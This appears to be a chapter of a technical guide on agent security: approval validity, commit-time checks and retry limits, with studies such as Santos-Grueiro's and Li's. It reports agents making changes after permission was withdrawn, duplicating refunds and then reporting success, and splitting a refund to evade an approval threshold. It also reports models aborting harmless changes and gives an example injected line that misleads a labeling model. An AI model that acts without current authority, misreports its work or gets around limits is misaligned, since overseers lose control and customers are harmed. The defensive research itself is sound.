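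A detector can also mask text that isn't sensitive. It may mistake the brand name Bialetti for a surname, and then the assistant can't tell which coffee maker the customer is complaining about. This is a good reason to test a detector on real traffic before it blocks anything. Microsoft's default policy for sensitive data in Copilot prompts starts in a simulation mode that only logs what it finds.

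The harm from a miss depends on what else protects the text. If the software has already checked that everyone who will read the answer may read the delivery note, a miss only puts a detail in the prompt that those readers could have looked up. If the detector is the only protection, every miss could disclose private text to a stranger. So a company shouldn't rely on a detector to make an open collection of customer emails safe for the public.

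An enterprise can have a model read stored files in advance and propose a label for each. People review the doubtful ones, and fixed rules then act on the labels. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) describes a similar control, planned for January 2027, which would keep files and emails out of an assistant's answers if earlier scanning had classified them as sensitive, even if they had no label. *Beyond Zero* (2026) goes further and has AI build a continuously updated description of the company's data and people, for use in access decisions that have to be quick. This may allow much finer distinctions than folders and groups do. An error in the description will affect every later request, but somebody can inspect the record and correct it.

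The files can mislead the detector. A document might contain the sentence "this text is public and needs no label", and a model that reads it may then leave the document unlabeled. A cautious company would let the detector add a restriction by itself but require a person to remove one. Over time the detector would restrict some harmless files, and employees would have to ask for access to them. The detector also has to read everything unmasked, so it should have no tools and no way to send text outside the company.

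## Approval validity: approvals that lapse or do not match the action

Emily's dashboard request, a refund above the assistant's ceiling and the removal of a label from a sensitive file may all need a person's approval. The software then has to determine what that person approved, whether the approval is still valid, and whether it covers the action about to run. This takes some care with an agent, because hours can pass between the approval and the action, and the agent may have rewritten the request in the meantime.

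*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws) for three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all the flaws. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, a person saw only part of a command but the product ran all of it, or an approval for one machine also worked on another. In the other five, the approval matched the action at first but remained in force after the facts behind it changed. For instance, the product would still run an approved script after its contents had changed.

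Fixing the 12 flaws required a closer match between what the person approved and what the product ran. Making approvals expire after ten minutes would not have fixed them. Seven of the 17 fixes record more detail in the approval or show the approver more of the action. These counts are weak evidence about other products, though, because 13 of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro left out forged approvals and actions that ran without approval.

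Ordinary software has had similar problems. Jenkins (2024), which makes software that builds and tests code automatically, disclosed a flaw that let people rerun an earlier build after someone had revoked approval for its script.

### Between the check and the action

Suppose the shop requires a supervisor's approval for refunds over $100. A supervisor approves the $120 refund for the coffee grinder at 14:02, and at 14:05 the gate confirms that the approval is valid. A few seconds later, the supervisor hears from the warehouse that the customer's parcel came back empty, and withdraws the approval. The refund tool then sends the money anyway. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the approval changed after the gate checked it and before the tool acted on it.

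Approvals that no longer match the action are an old problem in payments. The *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calls for a final check tied to the transaction's execution. It also suggests cancelling the user's authorization if anyone modifies the transaction afterwards.

Teams that review each other's code have adopted a similar rule, under which an approval counts only for the version that was reviewed. Otherwise, a developer could get a change approved and then add unreviewed code. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends a setting that cancels the approval when new code arrives. Under GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), that setting also cancels an approval if the starting point for comparing the change with the shared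 code moves.

An approval can go out of date even if nobody withdraws it. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a test with live models in which one session reads a file and queues an edit for approval. While it waits, a second session gets its own approval and saves a newer version of the file. If the first edit is then approved, it can overwrite the newer work. Comparing version numbers just before writing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because another session may save a change between the comparison and the write. To prevent this, the system has to compare and write in one atomic step, as databases can, so that no other change can come between them.

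In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) tested what a check at the write has to compare. Shu took 10,302 of agents' proposed tool calls and, after a first check, changed the circumstances of many of them so that 4,403 should no longer have gone ahead. With no later check, all 4,403 necessarily went ahead. A check at the write that compared only the action let through 60.5% of them, and one that compared only the permissions and surrounding facts let through 39.0%. Comparing everything stopped all 4,403 and still allowed the other 5,899 calls. Shu designed both the changes and the check, so the result mainly confirms that each comparison catches changes the other misses.

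### Five parts of a justification

Santos-Grueiro calls his rule commit-time authorization. It applies at the moment when a service commits a change, meaning that it writes the change permanently. At that moment, at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact action. A justification can have five parts, shown here for the refund:

| Part | What the software tests | For the coffee grinder |
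|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone with authority approved, and the approval is still in force | The supervisor's approval, neither expired nor withdrawn |
| Premises | The facts on which the approver relied are still true | The order is unchanged since the supervisor saw it |
| Dependencies | The steps that must come first have finished | The warehouse has received the broken grinder |
| Binding | The approval covers exactly this action | $120, for order 8812, to the card that paid |
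| Eligibility | This agent may still act by this route | Nobody has cancelled the task the agent is working on |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The company decides which other parts each action needs, since many refunds, for example, don't depend on a delivery to the warehouse.

Let c be the exact action, and let 𝒞 be the set of justifications available for it. If G, P, D, B and E stand for the five tests in the table, all run against the current records, the rule in simplified form is that the service may carry out c only if

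$$\exists J \in \mathcal{C}: \; G(J) \wedge P(J) \wedge D(J) \wedge B(J,c) \wedge E(J).$$

At least one justification J must pass every test the policy requires. It isn't enough for different justifications to pass different tests.

### An approval that nobody gave

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the difference with a ticket whose version number goes up with each edit. Suppose the ticket asks the company to send a laptop to a new employee. In version 7, her start date is Monday, and her manager gives approval 3 for the shipment. An edit then creates version 8, which postpones her start by two months. The manager gives approval 4 for the same shipment, then reconsiders and revokes approval 4, but nobody remembers to revoke approval 3.

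Neither approval now justifies sending the laptop. But a program that looks for each fact separately will find both of the facts it wants:

| Test | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Each fact taken separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the approval in force? | Yes | No | Yes, from approval 3 |
| Does it apply to version 8? | No, to version 7 | Yes | Yes, from approval 4 |
| Result | Refuse | Refuse | Send the laptop |

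The program has combined two pieces of evidence into a current approval of version 8, but the manager never left such an approval in force. Checking the signatures doesn't reveal the error because both pieces of evidence are genuine.

The remedy is to label each piece of evidence with the justification it belongs to and refuse any bundle whose labels differ. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, removing the label comparison let a mixed bundle through, and restoring the comparison blocked the write. The comparison took seven lines of code in the program that evaluates the evidence.

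If the manager had left approval 4 in force, the laptop could go out even though approval 3 had lapsed. A careful program still refuses the mixed bundle, but then checks approval 4's own complete evidence and accepts it. This matters in companies where two people can approve the same thing, because one person's withdrawal shouldn't cancel the other's approval.

Mixed approvals appear only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, and none of the 17 advisories involves one. A company with limited time should first make sure its approvals record the whole action.

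### How CommitGate applies the rule

CommitGate is Santos-Grueiro's implementation. When the agent proposes an action, it also sends identifiers for the evidence that might justify that action. CommitGate authenticates the evidence, reads the current records and looks for a complete justification. If it finds one, it sends the request to the service that holds the data, which repeats the search as part of the write.

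Santos-Grueiro compared four levels of protection on three small systems, testing each level with 12 legitimate and 12 unauthorized changes. With no protection, all 12 unauthorized changes went through. Rereading the record just before the write still let nine through, including every case in which the approval changed after the reread. Services that made the full check inside the write stopped all 12 unauthorized changes and allowed all 12 legitimate ones, with or without CommitGate in front of them, so the protection comes from that check. CommitGate refuses unauthorized changes earlier and reports which evidence is missing, and it becomes necessary when a service leaves some of the checks to it.

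Many companies keep approvals in one system and the records to be changed in another, so no single write can cover both. CommitGate handles this with a reservation. The approval system checks the justification and issues a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action on one version of the record. The system that holds the record uses up the permit in the same atomic step as the change.

The drawback is that a reservation can stay valid after the approval behind it has ended. In one test, the approval system issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, to expire at tick 12. The approver withdrew the approval at tick 11, but the reservation still worked until tick 12. A company that needs withdrawals to take effect immediately has to make reservations revocable too, or have the two systems coordinate each write.

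Very short time limits also cause problems, because a reservation can expire before it is used. In a desktop test with sixteen workers in a single program, the usual delay between issuing a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, so almost nothing finished within a 100-millisecond limit. When each worker ran as a separate process on cloud machines, more than 95% finished within that limit. An engineer therefore has to measure the delay in the actual system before choosing a limit.

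### Approvals that work once

European law already requires approvals for many electronic payments to be single-use and tied to a specific payment. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), when a bank must use strong customer authentication, it must accept the resulting code only once. For remote payments, the bank must also show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code is tied to both, so changing either invalidates it.

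Limiting an approval to a single use matters more when several agents share a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an employee who authorizes the purchase of one item. If two agents inherit the authorization and each checks only its own limit, they buy two. The software has to keep one shared record of what remains, and the first agent has to reserve the item there before ordering it, so that the second agent finds no authorized purchase left.

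*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system called EffectMatch that ties each approval to a specific result. The approver sees that result, such as which values will change, and the software then allows it to be produced once. If the facts have changed or the approval has expired, the attempt fails without using up the approval. If two workers try to use the same approval at the same time, only one can. A reply lost after the software has used the approval raises a separate question about retries.

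### What agents do when an approval disappears

Santos-Grueiro's largest experiment tested whether agents notice that they have lost permission. It used 18 synthetic office tasks, each ending in a permanent change to a record. The prompt permitted a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. The five models tested were Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and old.

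After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed another fact it depended on. The agent got no signal, a factual notice with the next result, or a tool for checking the current status. Each model had 36 runs without protection in each of these three conditions. The table shows how many runs completed the task with an unauthorized change. Anthropic's filters refused many of Fable's requests, so its figures cover only the runs it answered.

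| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The models are only partly to blame for the results in the first column. In 22 of the 36 runs, the owner withdrew the approval or closed the agent's route, and the agent could not detect this with its ordinary tools. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change by rereading a record, but GPT still completed 8 of them without authority and Gemma completed 13.

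The usual measures of success don't catch such actions. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three of the original τ-bench retail tasks and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet all made the change anyway in every run, and the official scorer, which checks only the end result, gave them full marks. A company that measures its assistant by completed tasks could therefore have the same problem without noticing.

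The coding experiment is closer to daily work. Agents built on OpenHands, an open-source system for software development, fixed one of two old bugs, tested the repair and published it to production. In some runs, the release owner silently withdrew permission after the agent had read it. When the release service checked only that the code base was in the expected state, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 of these runs. The code passed its tests each time, so the only fault was the missing permission. When the service also checked permission as part of the write, it blocked every publication to production for which permission had been withdrawn and allowed all 12 when permission still stood. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence either way.

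### Would a well-informed model be enough?

The notice column gives some support for leaving this decision to the model. When told plainly that the facts had changed, the three strongest models broke the rule once in 95 runs. One might conclude that companies should keep their agents better informed instead of building atomic checks.

Better notices are worth having because they are easy to add, and an early notice of a withdrawal can let an agent stop before it promises the customer anything. But a notice helps only if it arrives before the agent acts. Of Qwen's 15 unauthorized completions in the notice runs, 12 happened because it sent the write together with the preparation step, before a notice could reach it. A stronger model is less likely to do that, but an owner can still withdraw permission just after the model last reads the record.

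Letting the agent check whether its authority has changed is less reliable than notifying it. GPT used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs and nearly stopped making unauthorized changes. Sonnet, which had obeyed every notice, used the tool in 12 runs and completed 22 tasks without authority. In the coding runs, the release instructions named a status command, but GPT, Fable and Sonnet never used it before their first attempt to publish.

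LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it. In the version that Santos-Grueiro tested, LangChain showed the approver the facts as they stood when the model requested the call, and on approval it ran the call without reading them again. In 23 runs, the owner changed the facts during that pause, and all 28 waiting writes went through without valid authority. The model could not have prevented those writes, because it writes nothing between the approval and the action. When Santos-Grueiro repeated the cases with a check in front of the tool, the check refused all 28 writes.

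Models also tend to be too cautious when they have to judge evidence of this kind. In a narrower experiment, Santos-Grueiro showed each model a validation result and asked it to commit the change or abort. Apart from Qwen, the models seldom committed a change marked invalid. But GPT also aborted all 54 harmless changes, because it required a fresh check that the experiment didn't allow, and Sonnet aborted 32 of the 54. The answer "safe_commit" may have made them more cautious than usual. Still, a fixed check on the same facts would have allowed the harmless changes regardless of the model's confidence.

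### After a refusal

Agents mostly didn't look for a way around a check inside the write. If they had, the check would be less attractive. The release instructions in the coding tasks directed the agent to staging, a separate test site, if it lost permission for production. After that permission was silently withdrawn and the write was refused, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. Publishing to staging was the right response because staging had its own approval.

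In LangChain, the four models other than Qwen always reread the record after a refusal. In 20 runs, they then made 19 authorized changes and no unauthorized ones.

The office tasks had weaker results. Across the protected runs, each model had 42 cases in which there was still a legitimate way to continue, such as reading the new version or finishing an earlier step. GPT found it in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. In all 13 of Fable's other cases, Anthropic's filters refused a request. So even a good model will sometimes abandon work it could have finished, and the company needs someone to take over those cases. In another 66 cases per model, the owner had permanently withdrawn permission, and the only correct action was to stop.

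These agents had honest instructions and faced no attacker, and the protected route blocked whatever they tried. The runs are reassuring about ordinary behaviour after a refusal, but they don't test an agent that a prompt injection has told to keep trying other routes.

### The cost of exact approvals

CommitGate adds little computing time. Its initial check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer, on average, than a simpler program that received the same evidence and enforced the same policy. That difference is only the time added by CommitGate's format, and adding approval checks to a system without any would add more. The whole sequence, including issuing and using a reservation, usually took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which a customer wouldn't notice next to the time the model takes to write a sentence.

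The refusals of harmless work were the bigger problem. In the LangChain tests, each approval covered the whole version of a ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read voided the approval. This caused four refusals for Qwen and three for each of the other models. All five models also bundled two changes to the same ticket and got approval for both at version 7. The first change created version 8, which voided the approval for the second. A manager who had just approved both would probably find this needlessly strict.

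The problem is worse for busy records. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and fifteen failed because their approvals referred to a version that no longer existed. A longer expiry didn't help for the same reason.

Sellers have raised a similar objection to the European payment rule. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, argues that requiring customers to authenticate a purchase again when the amount changes is inconvenient and loses sales. It proposes allowing some change in the amount, for example when a substitution makes a grocery order cost slightly more than expected.

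Companies can avoid much of this without leaving the decision to the model. They can tie each approval to only the facts relevant to the action. When Santos-Grueiro did this, nine harmless changes all went through, whereas a counter that covered everything in the service blocked all nine. An approval can also cover a range or a batch. If the supervisor approves a refund "up to $130, to the original card", software can check a $127.50 refund against those terms as strictly as it checks an exact amount. The European rule permits one code for a batch of payments if the code specifies the total and the payees, and lets banks skip strong verification for some payments of up to €30.

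The supervisor should set that range, and the model shouldn't widen it. If the model can decide whether $127.50 is "close enough" to $120, it again has the discretion that the approval was meant to remove.

Silverlock's warning about constant prompts also applies here, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that they lead to broad "remember my approval" settings. But asking too seldom leaves old permissions in force. A permission that someone grants once to stop the prompts may later cover an action nobody considered. People may also approve requests without reading them, and no check at the time of the write can solve that.

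### Facts that nobody listed

Commit-time authorization checks only what the policy specifies. In 14 of the 17 advisories, the vendor's fix concerned the approval itself or a detail of the action, which every policy of this kind must cover. In the other three, the fix concerned a surrounding fact, such as the contents of a script, and commit-time authorization would have helped only if the policy had listed that fact as a premise.

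Shu's own system let through 25% of the invalid actions when tested on 2,560 attacks that other researchers had designed, because it didn't represent some of the facts that the attacks exploited. A reimplementation that Santos-Grueiro takes to be modelled on CommitGate let through 44.5%. He objects that its policy and service differed from his, which is fair, but a company that adopts such a system will also write its own policy. CONTINUITY, the defence published with the attacks, stopped all of them, but the test favoured it because the same researchers chose both the facts to protect and the ways to attack them.

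Santos-Grueiro has also proved, in the language LeanGuard uses, that if the policy checks the record's version, every justification his rule accepts contains a live approval given at the current version. The proof assumes that the evidence is accurate and that the systems supplying it never reuse an identifier. If the approval system reports a withdrawn approval as current, CommitGate accepts the report. In a test with such false reports, CommitGate's first check passed on all three systems. The approval records therefore need at least as much protection as the data they guard.

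Like any gate, CommitGate can't stop a refund that reaches the payment processor by another route. Santos-Grueiro didn't test outages or attempts to overload the approval system. A company has to decide beforehand what happens if that system is down. Refusing every action that needs approval is the safe choice for refunds, but a hospital might need an emergency procedure.

Withdrawing an approval may also come too late for work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may have used its credential to create another credential or start a background job, and that neither necessarily stops when someone cancels the original. *AID-Guard* (2026) addresses part of this by checking authority when the agent's request enters the system, when the system issues the permission, and when the agent uses it. Passing one check does not exempt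 the agent from the next. The operator still needs to know how far the work has got, because the software can drop a job that is waiting in a queue but cannot retrieve a confidential file that the agent has already emailed to a supplier.

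## Retry limits: repeated attempts and uncertain outcomes

Suppose a supervisor has approved the $120 refund for the coffee grinder, and the payment processor doesn't respond. Retrying often works, because many network failures last only a second or two, but it may also send the customer a second $120.

An assistant repeats itself for other reasons too. It may pass on a customer's second guess at a security code, or look for another tool after the gate has refused a call. These repetitions do different kinds of harm, so each needs its own limit:

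| What the assistant repeats | What can go wrong | What the software should count |
|---|---|---|
| A call that failed for a technical reason | An overloaded system, a large bill or a second refund | Attempts at this one action, in every layer of software |
| A guess at a code or password | A stranger gets into the account | Wrong guesses against this account, in every chat |
| A refused action, by another route | The action happens anyway | The total effect, such as all the money paid out on this order |

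### Counting attempts

Technical retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose a refund passes through the assistant's tool, the shop's payment service and a database client, and each makes up to four attempts before reporting a failure. The database may then receive 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls for one refund. If it was failing because it was overloaded, the retries add to the load. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its book on running large services, gives the same figure for a click on a web page. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers with three tries each, which make 243 calls.

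An agent adds another layer of retries, because the model can call the tool again whenever it reads an error. If the model also tries four times, 64 calls become 256. AWS usually retries at a single layer. Google also suggests limiting retries across a whole program, for example to 60 a minute, after which failed requests are not retried.

The danger from guessing depends on how many guesses the software allows. A random six-digit code has a million possible values, so five different guesses have a 5 in a million chance of success. With 100,000 different guesses, the chance is one in ten. Issuing a new code after each wrong guess barely helps, since the chance is still 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 9.5%. If the shop allows five guesses per chat, a stranger can make 100,000 guesses by opening 20,000 chats about the same account. The limit therefore has to apply to each account across all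 chats. Even then, somebody who makes five guesses at each of 200,000 accounts will get into one on average, so the shop also needs to watch for many wrong guesses from the same source.

A retry counter may miss attempts that get around a refusal without repeating the refused call. If the gate refuses a $120 refund because anything over $100 needs approval, a helpful agent may try two refunds of $60, or a store credit through a different tool. The gate has to add up what the shop has already paid out on order 8812, through every tool, and require approval if a new payment would bring the total above $100. Some second attempts are legitimate, such as sending a refund to the original card after the gate has refused a different one. A reasonable rule might let the agent correct itself a few times and then pass the task to a person.

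The software should keep the count of attempts in a record that the model can't write. If the limits are only in the prompt ("try at most three times"), the model has to count from the conversation, which can give the wrong number. The conversation shows only the model's own tool calls. According to AWS, the client software that programs use to call its services retries temporary errors automatically, so one call in the conversation may be several requests. A new chat starts at zero, and two simultaneous chats don't share a count. If software shortens a long conversation, the summary may omit failed attempts, much as the summaries in Hu's experiments omitted the word "unverified". A customer can also tell the model that the count has been reset.

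### Budgets for calls and money

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scan of 6,549 agent projects that reported 74 potential endless loops, slightly more than one per 100 projects. In 47 of these findings, the program put no limit on retries, tool calls or conversations between agents. One program kept asking a model for a plan until the plan arrived in the right format, so a model that kept getting the format wrong would have run up a bill indefinitely. The findings are faults in code, and nobody is known to have received such a bill, but limiting the number of rounds is a simple precaution.

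A company can also set a budget for each task, in calls or in money, and the software should check it before each call. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, tested a gateway that learns the cost of a call only after it returns. Such a gateway can't stop the call that exceeds the budget, only the calls after it. With $1 left out of $50, it would let a $6 call through and end at $55.

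*Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that reserves enough budget for the most a call could use before the call starts. It also counts usage against the budgets of the task's parent tasks, so an agent can't get a fresh budget by starting helpers. The software cancels the reservation only if the call definitely never began. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it counts the maximum as used. Having budget left doesn't give the agent permission to act, and it must still pass the other checks.

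### The refund that timed out

Charging the maximum is a safe way to handle an uncertain bill, but the refund itself is harder. Suppose the tool sends the request and hears nothing for thirty seconds. The processor may never have started the refund, may still be working on it, or may have paid the customer and lost the connection before it could reply. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score an agent's decision by working out its result in each case. For the grinder, the number of refunds would be:

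| What the shop does next | Refund never ran | Refund still running | Refund paid, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a new request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats the request with its original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An idempotency key is an identifier attached to a request so that repeating the request returns the first result instead of performing the action again. Without one, the obvious precaution is to check whether a refund has already been issued before sending another.

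In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), nine models carried out office tasks, such as billing customers and announcing a software release, on simulated services that sometimes failed. When an action had gone through but the reply was lost, the six strongest models checked before retrying and repeated the action in only 0.5% of episodes. They duplicated the action in 56% of episodes when the original request was still running. In those cases they checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original also took effect.

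More careful reasoning wouldn't solve this, because until a slow request takes effect, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had never run. An agent that always finishes the job within time *T* when the first request will never run must send the request again before *T*. It will therefore also send it again when the first request is only slow. If the first request then takes longer than *T* plus the time a change needs to become visible, the customer gets two refunds. Li proves that this holds for any agent that relies only on checking.

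Waiting helps if the company knows the longest possible delay. When late requests always took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking completed every action exactly once in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting up to an hour still left duplicates in 16% of episodes, and the average episode took about 50 minutes.

Access to a lookup tool could lead to more duplicate actions. After a failure that hid a completed or late action, the strongest models duplicated 13% of the actions they had no way to look up, but around 30% of the unprotected ones they could look up. They usually asked a person when they couldn't check, but relied on the lookup result when they could. They also seldom noticed the duplicates, and in 90% of the episodes with one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

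### How an idempotency key works

With a key, the shop can repeat the refund without knowing what happened to the first request:

1. The gate accepts the refund that the model proposed, creates a random key, and saves it with the order, amount and card.
2. The gate sends the request with the key, and the processor records both.
3. If no reply arrives, the gate sends the saved request again with the same key.
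4. The processor looks up the key. If it has already paid, it returns the first result. If it is still working, it treats the repeat as part of the same request. If it has no record of the key, it pays.

When Li let every risky action carry a key and changed nothing else, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Among retries of late requests, 432 reused the original key, and none caused a duplicate. In another 56, the agent had sent the first request without a key, and 68% of these retries caused duplicates. In the remaining two, the agent made up a new key, and both caused duplicates.

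These results are a good reason for the software to create the key and attach it to every attempt, including the first. Another reason is that a model can choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and, in some prompts, an invalid one as well. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time, but a company still gains nothing by leaving this choice to any of these models.

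After the timeout, the model may also change the refund amount, for example by writing refund(order=8812, amount=100) to deduct the shipping. Li's simulated billing service follows the rules of Stripe, a payments company, and rejects an old key sent with new details. That is the right result, because the $120 may already be on its way. If the second request used a new key, the customer could receive $220.

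Software can make this mistake too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes calculating the key from the agent's identity, the action, its arguments and the current time period. The model can't invent such a key, but changing the amount or retrying in the next period produces a new one. It is safer to create one key when the gate accepts the refund and to block any other refund on that order until the first is settled.

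Keys also expire. In the simulated service that Liu and colleagues describe, they last 24 hours. After that, the same key might pay the customer again. Let *W* be the set of possible histories that fit the evidence. Liu and colleagues' rule is that a retry is justified only if

$$\text{KeyProtects} \;\lor\; \forall w \in W:\; \text{Ended}(w) \wedge \text{NoEffect}(w).$$

Retrying a refund is safe only if a valid idempotency key still protects that exact request, or if evidence proves that the first attempt ended without paying and can't pay later. An empty search result usually doesn't prove this, because a slow refund would look the same.

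A company should also turn off automatic retries for any action without an idempotency key. In Li's tests, automatic retries by the client software reduced the share of episodes in which every action was done exactly once from 72% to 50%. The errors never reached the model, so it could not handle them carefully.

### KedgeFlow: one permission, one attempt

Many systems don't accept keys. For those, a company can at least make sure that one permission never leads to two attempts. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a way to do this for an agent that manages a company's servers. In its main example, the agent sets out to drain a node (take one machine out of service).

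The agent's proposal specifies the machine and the expected version of its record. A controller, which the agent can't alter, checks the proposal against company policy and evidence such as monitoring data or a human review. The agent's claim that somebody approved the action doesn't count as evidence. If the proposal passes, the controller issues a signed grant for exactly that action, which refers to a single-use allowance. The controller can replace an unused grant, but the new grant refers to the same allowance, so the agent doesn't gain a second use.

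The agent then presents the grant to a gateway, the only component that can obtain a credential for changing the machine. The gateway checks that the request matches the grant, claims the allowance, obtains the credential, confirms that the authority is still current, and sends the command.

The claim stops two tasks from using one permission at the same time. KedgeFlow checks and updates the allowance in one atomic step, in a database that all the gateways share, so the allowance is already gone when KedgeFlow checks it for the second task.

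If the machine doesn't reply, the gateway records the outcome as unknown, and the allowance stays used. The agent can't get it back with a new request number or a replacement grant. The company may query the machine for the outcome, but the query doesn't resend the command or restore the allowance. Another attempt requires reliable evidence that the first had no effect, protection in case it takes effect late, and a fresh decision by the controller.

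He and Yu tested the allowance by having 32 or 128 clients compete for each one. Across 6,560 attempts on 82 allowances, exactly one client succeeded for each allowance, and the database refused the rest. When 32 calls with the same grant reached the gateway together, only one command reached the simulated machine. In another test, the machine carried out the command but returned an error, so the gateway recorded the outcome as unknown and refused a second call, even with a new request number. All 58 of their software tests passed.

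These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but in easy conditions. He and Yu ran everything on one workstation, with a scripted agent and a simulated target. They didn't test crashes. If the gateway crashes after claiming the allowance but before sending the command, the company loses its permission without having sent anything, and the prototype can't fix this yet.

KedgeFlow also can't detect a duplicate request that has its own approval. If two tasks each ask to refund order 8812 and the controller approves both, both refunds go out. The controller has to detect the duplicate before it approves the second request. In one test, a deliberately lax policy allowed a harmful action, and KedgeFlow carried it out.

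For the coffee grinder, KedgeFlow alone could leave the customer waiting while somebody contacts the processor. Combining it with a key would be better, because the gateway could repeat the original request under the claim it already has, and no agent would need a new permission.

### Agenra: limits that last through a task

Some tasks legitimately need the same action several times. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a policy language in which each permission specifies an action, the things it may affect, and how many times the agent may use it. Agenra stores these counts outside the conversation and keeps them throughout the task. It counts each use before the tool runs, and the use still counts if the tool fails. In their main example, an agent may send a report to Alice once. If the mail tool fails, the agent can't try again, because the message may already have been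 sent.

Limits like these can interact in unexpected ways. Agenra searches the permissions in order and counts each action against the first one that covers it and has a use left. Suppose permission 1 lets a task delete folder B once, and permission 2 lets it delete folder A once. An administrator then widens permission 1 to cover one deletion of either folder.

| Calls | Before the change | After the change |
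|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | Uses permission 2, then permission 1 | Uses permission 1, then refuses B |
| Delete A, then A again | Uses permission 2, then refuses | Uses permission 1, then permission 2 |

The administrator only added a folder to a permission, but the agent can no longer finish the original job. It can also delete folder A twice, which matters if somebody has recreated it in between. Neither permission has exceeded its limit, because the limits apply to permissions, not folders. A separate count for each folder would prevent the second deletion.

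A better search could save the original job here, but no search can do so in every case. Suppose one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C. When the agent deletes A, the software must count the deletion against one of them before anyone knows whether the next request will be for B or C.

Agenra makes these decisions in a core written in Lean, the language LeanGuard uses. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that the core allows an action only if both the user's permissions and the application's own limits cover it, and that no permission exceeds its limit. Lean has checked selected parts of this argument against the code that runs. The proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time and don't cover the Python code that translates the policy and runs the tools.

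Lean also checks proposed changes to a policy, and certifies a change only if the agent can still do everything it could before. Of 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The widened permission fails this check. Raising Alice's limit from one email to two does not fail, because it only adds the ability to send the report twice, so somebody still has to decide whether the change is safe.

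### What the model can decide

Within these limits, the model can decide whether another attempt is worthwhile. If an order lookup has failed twice and the customer only wants a delivery date that is in an email they pasted into the chat, the assistant can read the date there. If a customer is upset and has explained the problem three times, the assistant should probably hand over to a person before reaching any limit.

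The model is also good at working out what to change in a failed request. In Li's tests, some services clearly reported that they were busy or that a field had a new name, and agents caused duplicates in only 0.4% of these episodes. Ordinary software can wait and retry when a service is busy, but it may not be able to repair a request that uses an old field name. The model can read the error message and correct the name.

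To make these choices, the model needs input showing whether the action failed or its outcome is unknown. After a definite failure, it can correct the request. After a timeout on a refund, it should keep the arguments unchanged and tell the customer that the refund isn't confirmed. The software should also add the unknown outcome to any report that goes to staff, since agents often report success after causing a duplicate.

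Promising the model more help than the software provides can increase duplicates. Li added software that told the model it would check before any repeat. For late requests, GPT-6 Sol then asked a person in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The model apparently relied on the check, which couldn't detect requests that were still running.

### Limits set too low

A strict retry limit creates work for staff. Suppose 2% of 10,000 monthly refund requests fail for temporary reasons, and the failures are independent. Staff would handle 200 refunds if each request got one attempt, but only four if each got two. During an outage, an immediate second attempt will probably fail too, so AWS recommends waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay so that clients don't all retry at once.

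Low limits on guesses can also block real customers who mistype codes or whose names speech recognition misspells, as with the electricity company's callers. If a few wrong guesses lock an account, a stranger can deliberately lock the customer out. The company can reduce this harm by keeping the lock short and offering another way to verify identity.

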